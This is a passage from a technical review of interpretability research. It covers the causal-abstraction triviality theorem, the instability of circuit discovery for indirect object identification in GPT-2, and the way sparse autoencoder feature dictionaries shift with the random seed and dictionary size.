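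The theorem does not cover random networks, because they do not solve the task. The table shows why they can still come close to perfect accuracy. Translating activations into the new coordinates and back changes nothing, so when source and base are the same, the map cannot correct the network's output. If a network gets all four XOR inputs wrong, it fails on the four pairs in which source and base are the same, but the map can still produce the right output for the other twelve, for an accuracy of 75%. With 1,000 possible inputs, source and base would be the same in only one pair in 1,000, so a network that got every input wrong without intervention could score 99.9%.

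### Finding such maps in practice

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but researchers might still be unable to find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained three kinds of map. The simplest used the neurons as they are. The second was linear, and could rotate or reflect the activation space but not bend it. The third was a reversible neural network, which could bend the space and whose complexity they could adjust.

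The first task presents four objects, each a list of four numbers. The network must determine whether the first two objects have the same relation (equal or different) as the last two. A network with three hidden layers of 16 units learned this almost perfectly. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. Linear maps fitted this algorithm much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which a researcher might take as a clue to where the network computes the equalities. Non-linear maps fitted it nearly perfectly in every layer, so their fit gave no such clue.

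They then tried the same algorithm on networks with random weights. The most complex map reached an accuracy of over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing. That figure is the best of five runs, so it doesn't show the typical accuracy.

For one algorithm, whose only intermediate variable is a copy of the first object, accuracy stayed near 50% with every map. When Sutter and colleagues trained the non-linear map on 1.28 million examples, its accuracy did not exceed 55% even on those examples. When they trained it on only 1,000, it reached over 99% on that set. They conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for the very complicated function that the proof describes. So although the proof shows that a map exists for any algorithm, they could not train one for every algorithm.

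In their most informative small experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm each network used. They trained two networks to compute the same logical function of three equalities, P, Q and R, with the intermediate results in a layer they chose. The first network was trained to compute "P and Q" and "Q and R", then check whether either held. The second was trained to compute Q and "P or R", then check whether both held. With linear maps, the right algorithm had a near-perfect score in both networks, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first and 65% in the second. With non-linear maps, the wrong algorithm scored about as well as the right one.

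The language-model experiments used the Pythia family, whose developers released checkpoints saved during training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm uses a single variable to record whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and answers with the other person.

Of four model sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. Yet when the weights were random, non-linear maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to all four. For the two smallest models, the fit was worse after training than before. A researcher who relied only on how well the maps fit would conclude that training had removed the algorithm from these two models, when they never had it.

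The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task about 3,000 steps into training. The most complex map scored nearly 100% at every checkpoint, including the one before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model's did. Sutter and colleagues repeated the comparison on five versions of this model trained from different random seeds, and most gave similar results. In one version they found no map that worked, which they attribute to poor training of the map.

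### Allowing only linear maps

One way to avoid the theorem's conclusion is to allow only linear maps. The proof then fails, because its lookup-table map is far from linear. The justification for this restriction is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode each piece of information in a linear subspace, spanned by one or a few directions in activation space.

The experiments give some support to this restriction. Linear maps identified the algorithm researchers had trained into a network, but did badly on language models that had not yet learned the task. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, add that nobody has found a variable that a pretrained large language model uses and encodes non-linearly.

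Smaller networks do provide a counterexample. Geiger and colleagues describe recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks represent a sequence as a sum of vectors. Each vector's direction encodes a symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. If a symbol occurs twice, its two vectors lie along the same line, so a linear map cannot separate them.

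Restricting the method to linear maps makes failure ambiguous. When no linear map fits, the network may not use the algorithm, or it may use the algorithm but encode a variable non-linearly. Researchers also cannot use the restricted method to test the linear representation hypothesis, because the method now assumes it. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They find it natural to prefer linear maps because the scores from these maps follow the model's own performance, but they cannot give a formal reason why this should count in the maps' favour.

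Linear maps can also mislead. The parasite features described earlier arose with linear maps, and in the Pythia experiments a linear map's score was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. Sutter and colleagues suggest that the map may have learned part of the task.

A compromise would be to allow non-linear maps but penalise complexity. Researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. They proposed several ways to trade accuracy against complexity, including tests of how much a probe can memorise, but did not settle on one. Sutter and colleagues call the corresponding problem for causal abstraction the non-linear representation dilemma. They recommend deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to think the relevant features are linear.

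### Testing the map on new cases

The map in the proof is extremely overfitted, since it relies on knowing the right output for every combination of source and base. This suggests a different defence, accepting a map only if it also works on cases unlike those used to train it.

In the Pythia experiments, Sutter and colleagues already used different sentences for training and testing, but the same names appeared in both. When they used different names as well, they could no longer find a map that worked on the random model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still scored perfectly and the linear map did reasonably well. The test therefore separates the trained model from the random one without assuming anything about linearity. This is the most encouraging result in the paper, although it comes from one layer of one model size.

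The random networks on the equality task show the risk of relying too much on tests with new inputs. The inputs were random numbers, so the test objects were already new, yet the map still scored over 80%. This is probably because a small random network preserves much of its input, and the map, itself a neural network, learned to compare the objects. The map would then generalise well, but its score would describe the map rather than the network. A null baseline would reveal this by showing the random network's high score.

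Requiring generalisation has other drawbacks. Someone must decide which differences count as new, such as new names, new sentence structures or a new language, and a map may pass one test and fail another. Failure is also hard to interpret, because a map trained on too few names may fail on new ones even if the network does use the algorithm. And the theorem covers every possible input, so a perfect map for the new names exists too, and the test can rule out only the maps that training happens to find.

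### Separating implementation from explanation

Philosophers raised a version of this problem long before interpretability researchers did. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever we can map its states onto the computation's states. Such mappings are so easy to find that ordinary objects would implement almost any computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also affect one another in the way the computation's parts do. Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument because it succeeds even with this causal requirement.

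They keep the definition of implementation and accept that, if any reversible map is allowed, a network that meets the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. Their reason is that the map gives control over the network. For any change to the algorithm's variables, it specifies a matching change to the network, and researchers can change one variable without disturbing the others. They set a stricter standard for explanation than for implementation, because an algorithm that a network implements in this minimal sense may explain very little about it.

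They illustrate the gap with a circuit that compares two pairs. The natural algorithm sets B₁ to 1 if the first pair matches and B₂ to 1 if the second pair matches, then returns 1 if B₁ equals B₂. The circuit instead has a part D₁ that checks the first pair and a part D₂ that computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. No single part checks the second pair, but we can recover B₂ by checking whether D₁ equals D₂. For example, if D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, the two inputs in the second pair must differ.

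With this relabelling, the circuit implements the natural algorithm, although D₁ has no influence on the output. To intervene on B₁, we have to rewire D₂ so that it ignores the first pair, a much more drastic change than setting one part to a new value. Many people would deny that the circuit really uses the natural algorithm. Geiger and colleagues think this intuition is about what makes a good explanation.

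On their view, a good explanation helps us predict what a system will do in circumstances we have not observed, including after further training. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces. If we explain this by the natural algorithm, we should expect the child to cope when we replace the faces with arrows pointing up or down, because the same steps apply. An algorithm that fits only through an elaborate relabelling of the child's brain states gives us no reason to expect this. They cite experiments by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would behave on altered versions of a task.

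This position keeps the definition of implementation simple, but it makes the claim that a network implements an algorithm very weak. A perfect interchange score no longer supports the stronger claim that most researchers want to make. The evidence needed for that claim depends on the purpose of the explanation and on how the system learns. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between kinds of system and between tasks, and they offer no general rule for choosing them.

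They also take some reassurance from how hard the maps are to find, noting that multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That was true only for the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, the same kind of network learned maps that fitted almost perfectly, even on language models with random weights. The maps being hard to train is therefore not much protection, and it may become less as researchers use larger maps.

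### Building the explanation in during training

Madsen and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion. They argue that post-hoc methods look for structure that ordinary training had no reason to create, and that developers should create it deliberately. Their language model, Steerling-8B, has an extra module just before its output. The module writes the score of each candidate word y as

score(y) = Σ φ(c, y) + ρ(y),

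where φ(c, y) is the contribution of a named concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. The sum is exact because the model computes its output this way. Madsen and colleagues drew the concepts from a library of over 33,000, which they compiled from millions of documents before training. They report that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of open models of similar size, which their developers trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

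This approach doesn't help with models that already exist. Madsen and colleagues also acknowledge that the guarantee covers only how the concepts add up to an output, not how the earlier layers compute the concepts. Even the concepts' names can be wrong. In their example, a concept called "sports" might also carry hidden information about gender. The sum would still predict exactly what happens when someone turns the concept down, but someone reading the label would misunderstand why.

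## One language task in GPT-2 and thousands of ways to find its circuit

A method can pass a comparison with random networks and still give two researchers different explanations of the same trained network. The best-studied case is a small grammatical task in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers published a circuit for this task in 2022, but later work has shown that the circuit researchers find depends heavily on how they search for it and test it.

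### The task and its first circuit

The task is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The same task includes the sentences about Juana and Kristi, for which non-linear maps fitted an algorithm to random Pythia models. A logit is the raw score a model gives a candidate word, and researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

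Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found that GPT-2 small prefers the right name in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, most of which contribute to three steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred before.
2. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers later heads away from "John".
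3. Heads called name movers attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

If this account is right and GPT-2 rules out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause mistakes. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the share of wrong answers rose from 0.7% to 23%. An extra mention of "John" caused no such rise.

To test the circuit as a whole, they overwrote the attention heads outside it and left the MLPs alone. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. The circuit did worse on a stricter test, called completeness, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and checks whether the two still perform alike. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference.

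### How the test affects the score

The 87% figure depends on the details of the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices that researchers make when they remove, or ablate, parts of a network. The seven earlier studies it compares each used a different combination.

One choice is what replaces a removed activation. Researchers can use zeros, which erase everything the component contributes. They can also use an average over many sentences, which erases only what varies between them, such as which name occurred, and keeps what they share, such as that a name should come next. A third option is to insert the activation from one other sentence, which is called resampling.

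When Miller and colleagues retested the 2022 circuit, replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages. Ablating at every word position, instead of only where the circuit's description called for it, also lowered the score. Ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. The version closest to the original hypothesis ablated connections at specific positions. Its median score was well above 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

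The circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. If we average first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. If we compute a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores from the same circuit by averaging last.

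The correct circuit can also depend on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues showed this with a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program and that computes what share of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Resampling leaves this information intact, so the circuit doesn't need the connection, but replacing the values with zeros destroys the information, so the connection has to be included. An earlier study had searched for circuits using resampling but compared the results with the correct circuit for zero ablation, which made three search algorithms appear to fail. All three were perfect when compared with the correct circuit for resampling.

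Researchers therefore sometimes find different circuits because they are asking different questions. A researcher who wants to know how GPT-2 chooses between two names can ablate with averages, while one who also wants to know how it predicts that a name comes next needs to ablate with zeros. But the choice between averaging before or after taking percentages does not correspond to any obvious difference in what a researcher wants to know about the network.

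### Redundant pathways

When Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference dropped by only 5%. The drop was small because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the same function.

When a network has redundant parts, circuits with no shared components can pass the same test, as in the earlier network whose two nodes each copied the input. Suppose two paths, P and Q, can each make the model favour "Mary". In one network both paths are always active, while in another Q becomes active only when P is missing. The table gives the logit difference in favour of "Mary".

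| Paths left in place | Both always active | Q is a backup |
|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 2 + 2 = 4 | 4 + 0 = 4 |
| P only | 2 | 4 |
| Q only | 2 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If the test is whether the model still picks "Mary", each path passes on its own in both networks. A researcher who removed one path at a time would see no wrong answers and might decide that neither path matters. If the circuit must keep at least 80% of the logit difference, neither path passes on its own in the first network, and only P does in the second. The choice of test therefore affects how many circuits count as valid.

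Compensation of this kind is common. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which disabling one attention layer makes another increase its contribution. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for single heads on ordinary text. They started from a head's direct effect, which is what it adds to the right word's logit without going through later components. They then defined

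self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

Perhaps 30% of the repair comes from a normalising step that divides the residual stream by its overall size. Removing a head usually reduces that size, so the step scales up everything that remains. Ablation can therefore understate a head's contribution even when no other head acts as its backup.

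*All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search for alternative circuits in GPT-2 that penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from the previous ones. For IOI, the search produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that both chose the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either circuit, which is the usual measure of overlap. After twenty searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit.

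The paper argues that these circuits are all active in normal operation, not backups, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the circuits exist. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, no better than guessing, although 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. So the second circuit isn't an independent backup. Either both circuits need the 96 connections they share, or the rest of the network interferes with the second circuit when the first is missing.

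The smallest circuit they found is also a reason for caution. It has three connections, running from the input through the first MLP to one attention head and then to the output, and it is right 86.7% of the time when everything else is set to zero. Wang and colleagues had classified this same head as a negative name mover, because it lowers the score of the names it attends to. A likely explanation is that the zeros leave the head with no information about which words to attend to, so it attends evenly to the whole sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the score of "John" more. If so, the circuit gets the right answer through a shortcut that the ablation created. The three connections do matter in the intact model, though. Removing any one of them made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%.

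### Running the search in 15,840 ways

Miller and colleagues mostly tested existing circuits. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) instead tried different combinations of the choices that go into finding a circuit. The study used GPT-2 small and the IOI task, and took every option from a published implementation.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective that guides the search | 7 |
| What replaces a removed activation | 7 |
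| Source of the altered sentences | 4 |
| Score used to judge a circuit | 4 |
| Cut-off that determines its size | 3 |
| Version of the prompts | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Only five of the seven replacement methods use altered sentences, so the plan had 18,480 combinations, which Mahale calls specifications. The software crashed on one search objective, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these, no circuit met the cut-off. The other 7,561 each yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

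This overlap is about as low as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found between two circuits deliberately made to differ, but differences in size partly explain it. The circuits compared here ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. A circuit of 10 can overlap at most 0.1% with one of 10,000, even if the larger circuit contains all of it, and about 18% of pairs matched these two sizes.

Overlap is also a poor guide to whether two analysts would report the same conclusion. Mahale therefore wrote a program that summarizes each circuit in a short standard statement of where it mainly lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). All nine possible statements occurred. The most common, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the specifications. The next most common, "late layers, sparse", contradicts the first and came from 28.5%.

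The flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different statements. If N specifications yield a statement and n_c of them yield statement c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

Suppose six of ten analysts locate the behaviour in early layers, three in late layers and one in the middle. The analysts form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, of which 6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 36 agree. The flip rate is 1 − 36/90, or 60%.

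It was 73.2% for the 7,561 specifications. The maximum with nine statements is about 89%, which would require all nine to be equally common. Before the main run, Mahale had decided that the evidence would count as unstable if the value was above 20%.

### How much of the instability comes from circuit size

Agreeing on a single choice lowers the flip rate only a little. The score was the most influential choice, yet specifications that used the same score still had a flip rate of 59.4%. Fixing any other single choice left the rate above 70%. The following comparisons show that size mattered more.

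| What Mahale compared | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Full statements, all pairs | 73.2% |
| Layers only, all pairs | 57.3% |
| Layers only, circuits of equal size | 27.1% |
| Layers only, random circuits of equal size | 38.2% |

At equal size, the discovered circuits were more stable than random sets of connections, so the search does find something about the network. Without this control, random circuits had appeared more stable, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because a large random circuit touches every component of the network and so always produces the same statement.

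27.1% is a better estimate than 73.2% of how often analysts would disagree about where the behaviour lies, but it may be too low for the circuits people care about. It includes 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. Circuits this large always led to the same statement as others of their size, and so did random circuits. At every smaller size, the flip rate was between 34% and 58%.

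The study may also exaggerate the disagreement. A third of the surviving circuits had just ten connections, and the smallest circuits were about 51% accurate, close to chance for a choice between two names. A careful analyst would not present such a circuit as an explanation. The study also tests every combination of options, which gives rare combinations the same weight as common ones. A flip rate for circuits that perform the task well would be more informative.

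Discarding more than half of the specifications also left the four scores unevenly represented. One lost almost none of its specifications and another lost 78%, so a single score accounts for 52% of the results instead of the planned 25%. The study covers only one small model and one task, but Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M.

### Whether different circuits do the same computation

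Differences in connections matter less if the circuits all compute the same thing, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* concludes that its Pythia circuits do. Its researchers extracted 75 circuits from five models for a copying task, varying only how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits for rare and common words had different connections. But adding the connections that seemed specific to one group of words improved performance on the other groups 81–97% as much as it did on that group. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that the researchers trained to use two different rules.

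Mahale measured whether the GPT-2 circuits were interchangeable by checking if they got the same sentences right. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of sentences on average. However, circuits with these accuracies would agree on about 59.7% even if their successes were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa was 0.015 here and stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

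This is good evidence that the circuits in Mahale's study are not all equivalent. The smallest circuits' mistakes would differ anyway because their answers are close to random, so the larger circuits are a better test. These were up to 95% accurate but still made their mistakes on largely different sentences, which we would not expect if they carried out the same computation. The two studies don't contradict each other, because the Pythia researchers kept the search method fixed and used circuits that mostly performed the task well. Equivalent circuits may be common when only the prompts vary and less common when the search method varies.

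The model may also have no single mechanism for the task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, wrote variants of four tasks, for example with three people in the sentence instead of two. They found a circuit for each variant and tried it on the others. In 43 of 136 pairs of variants across three models, each variant's circuit worked on the other. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in 7 neither did. For IOI, both circuits worked in 3 of 21 pairs.

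The usual tests would not reveal such a mixture. When Rai and colleagues combined addition problems with questions about which object is in which box, the search returned one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 matches the full model. Circuits found on one task alone did as well as the combined circuit or slightly worse on that task, and very badly on the other. A circuit can therefore score high even if it merges two mechanisms. This may explain some of the disagreement about IOI, since Miller and colleagues found that the 2022 circuit scored higher when the sentence named the two people in one order than in the other.

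### Variation from the sample of sentences

Researchers can run the model on only a limited number of sentences, so part of the variation is sampling noise. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats a circuit as an estimate from data, like an average in an opinion poll. The search scores each connection on many sentences, averages the scores and keeps the connections that rank highest. A small change in an average can therefore add a connection to the circuit or remove it.

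They first measured the effect of each connection exactly, by patching it in GPT-2 small. Across sentences, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. Exact patching is slow, so most searches approximate it with gradients. With this approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

To measure the effect on circuits, they used the bootstrap, a standard way to estimate sampling noise. They drew 100 new datasets from the original sentences, allowing repeats, and ran the circuit search on each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits overlapped by 56% on average. With paraphrased prompts, the overlap was about 80%.

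Changing the settings could have a larger effect. In a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, one pair of IOI circuits had nine and six connections and shared only one, an overlap of 7%. The output of each circuit differed from the full model's on 69% of inputs. Like Mahale's smallest circuits, these were poor explanations, and instability among poor explanations is less worrying than instability among good ones.

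Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap under the bootstrap is above 80%. They also point out that instability does not prove that several explanations are equally good, since more data or better approximations might remove some of it. More data would not remove redundancy, because either path in the two-path network would still pass the test of picking "Mary".

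Stability also depends on the level of detail. In Mahale's study, the random seed determined the prompts, and fixing it lowered the flip rate by only 0.1 percentage points. The connections may change from sample to sample while the circuit stays in the same layers. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe circuits from the same family of methods as highly stable when the data are resampled. The level of detail might also explain this result, because their toolkit, developed at the company Lexsi Labs, scores whole components or neurons instead of connections.

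Sampling noise in a circuit's score is easier to deal with. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, attaches confidence intervals to the results of interventions. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound guarantees a margin of ε with probability 1 − δ after

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

randomly chosen tests. A margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 tests, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400. On IOI circuits in GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods turned out to lack statistical support. Such intervals apply to one fixed score and one kind of intervention, so they leave open which score and intervention to use.

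### A rule for filing circuit evidence

Mahale's interest in statements comes from the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. The documentation must describe the system's general logic, and people affected by certain automated decisions have a right to a meaningful explanation. A provider might offer a circuit as part of this evidence. Mahale argues that it is worth filing only if a second competent analyst would reach a compatible conclusion, and proposes a procedure for checking this:

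1. List the choices an analyst could defend, with a source for each.
2. Publish the program that turns a circuit into a statement.
3. Run the specifications and find the share π* that gives the most common statement.
4. Accept the statement at tolerance α only if π* ≥ 1 − α.

The provider would also report the flip rate and how many specifications yielded no circuit. The loosest tolerance Mahale considered, 20%, requires at least 80% of specifications to agree. Agreement was only 41.1% for the GPT-2 statement and 72.9% for even the vaguest version, which distinguished only two possible statements.

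The rule spares a regulator from having to decide which specification is right. But a provider could pass by listing few choices, or by making the statement so vague that every circuit satisfies it. So the regulator would still have to judge whether the list is complete and the statement is informative. A statement that passed could also be false if all the specifications shared an error.

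## Feature dictionaries that change with the random seed

The random seed hardly affected the conclusions in Mahale's study of GPT-2 circuits. It matters much more for a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because it sets the random initial weights. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn such different dictionaries that most features in one have no close counterpart in the other.

### How an SAE builds its dictionary

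For an activation vector h, an SAE computes a sparse list z and a copy ĥ:

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The encoder W scores every feature for this input, and the function σ sets most scores to zero. The columns of the decoder D are the feature directions, and b and c are constant offsets.

In the older design, σ replaces negative scores with zero (ReLU), and the loss is the squared error of the copy plus a penalty of α times the sum of the entries of z. The newer TopK design doesn't need this penalty because σ keeps only the k largest scores.

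The loss doesn't depend on the order of the features, so feature 12 in one SAE may correspond to feature 9,000 in another. Researchers pair features by the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The studies below mostly count two features as a match if their similarity is at least 0.7, an angle of at most 46°. Such matches rarely occur by chance, because two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

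### When the data single out a dictionary

Suppose the activations are points in a plane, all at distance 1 from the origin, and the SAE has three features, of which only one can be active at a time. A sensible dictionary has three directions 120° apart. If a point lies at an angle θ from the nearest direction, its best reconstruction has a squared error of sin²θ. We can rotate the whole dictionary and see how the average error changes, first for points spread evenly around the circle and then for points that all lie in three directions 120° apart.

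| Turn away from the arms | Error, points spread evenly | Error, points on three arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.29 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| 60° | 0.29 | 0.75 |

If the points lie along arms, one dictionary fits them best, but if they are evenly spread, every rotation of the dictionary fits equally well and the starting weights decide which one the SAE learns. Two dictionaries 60° apart would then share no features under the 0.7 rule, because their nearest directions have a similarity of only 0.5, even though both describe the plane equally well.

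Researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to recover hidden factors from data. Two independent, normally distributed factors of equal variance form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data reveals the original axes. Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that methods cannot recover separate factors from unlabelled data without assumptions about both the data and the model. Khemakhem and colleagues showed in 2020 that recovery becomes possible, up to simple transformations, if researchers also observe something that shifts the factors, such as a time stamp or a class label. SAEs have no such extra variable, so they rely on sparsity to concentrate the data along distinct directions.

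Several theorems give conditions under which that is enough. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that when almost every input contains a single true feature, the true directions minimise the loss, and that they are the only minimum if the SAE has exactly as many features as the data. The proof assumes that no two true directions point partly the same way. Our three arms meet this condition, but at most 2d directions can do so in d dimensions, or 1,536 in GPT-2 small. SAEs for that model often have ten times as many features, so the theorem covers an unusually easy case. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) allows more features than dimensions, even if their number is unknown, provided that each input contains only a few. Under that condition, its result identifies the smallest set of features that fits.

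*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give approximately the same dictionary and the same lists z, apart from the order and signs of the features. Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still give different lists z. For example, suppose a dictionary contains the directions east, north and north-east, and two features can be active at once. The point two steps east and one step north equals 2 × east + 1 × north, and also 1 × east + 1.41 × north-east. Both reconstructions are exact, so two SAEs with this dictionary could disagree about whether "north" is active.

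Nelson and colleagues prove that both the dictionary and the lists are nearly unique if the copies are accurate, features that occur together are close to perpendicular, and features occur in varied enough combinations. On synthetic data from a known dictionary, an SAE redesigned to meet these conditions learned almost the same dictionary every time. Matched features had an average similarity of 0.999, against 0.61 for a standard TopK SAE. On activations from Pythia-160M, the redesigned SAE did slightly worse than the standard one (0.80 against 0.81), even though it copied the activations better. They suspect that training fails to find the best solution. A smaller change, letting entries of z be negative so that one feature could replace two opposite ones, raised the overlap between the features that two runs activated on the same input from 40% to 63%.

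### How many features two seeds share

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. In an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. In one with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-160M, 42% were shared.

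Training more SAEs reduced the number of features without a counterpart, but slowly. With nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight.

The unshared features are often easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Yet its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A clear label therefore tells us little about whether a feature would survive a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that we should not treat it as an exhaustive list of the features a model truly uses. The experiment rules out an exhaustive list, but it does not settle whether the 30% of features that recur are ones the model truly uses.

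### Features that split and merge

The dictionary also depends on its size, which researchers have to choose before training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features, trained on GPT-2 small. They moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and checked whether the smaller one then reconstructed the activations more accurately.

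Some features improved the copies, so the smaller SAE had missed something. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", and the 768-feature SAE had nothing similar. Other features made the copies worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information in another form. The larger SAE had often split a broad feature into narrower ones. In earlier work by Bricken and colleagues, a feature for base64 text split into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII.

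Features can also merge. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six features and use two of them for a blue square, while a larger one might learn all nine combinations and use one. If the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular, have length 1 and each have an entry of 1, the sparsity penalty is 2α. A single "blue square" direction of length 1 gives the same perfect reconstruction with an entry of √2, so the penalty is about 1.41α. The larger SAE therefore gets a lower loss, even though its features don't separate the colour and shape that the network represents.

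Leask and colleagues looked for such mergers by training a second SAE on the 49,152 feature directions of the first. It represented the direction for "Albert Einstein" as a sum of features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. When a language model was given descriptions of the parts and five candidate features, it picked the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so they may miss much of what distinguishes "Einstein". The experiment gives good reason to doubt that features of large SAEs are indivisible, but weaker reason to think that the parts are the real units.

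### Ninety-six SAEs for one layer

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, gave every feature its own stability score. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features of which 64 could be active at once. All of them saw the same data in the same order. With one SAE as the anchor, the reappearance rate of its feature i is

p(i) = (number of other SAEs that have a feature with similarity ≥ 0.7 to i) / 95

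A feature with a match in 57 of the other SAEs has a rate of 0.6. The mean rate was about 0.75. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. About half of the features were stable and 8–10% were unstable. They report little about the roughly 40% in between, because their comparisons mostly concern the two extremes.

Stable features contribute more than unstable ones to the SAE's copy of an activation and to GPT-2's predictions. The researchers deleted features from the copy and put the damaged copy back into GPT-2. Deleting unstable features barely affected the accuracy of the copy or GPT-2's prediction of the next word, whereas deleting far fewer stable ones clearly harmed both. Unstable features are active less often, at 0.18% of positions against 0.44%, but this can't explain the result, because the researchers deleted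 four of them for every stable one, which more than makes up for the difference. Part of the explanation may be that stable features reach higher values when active.

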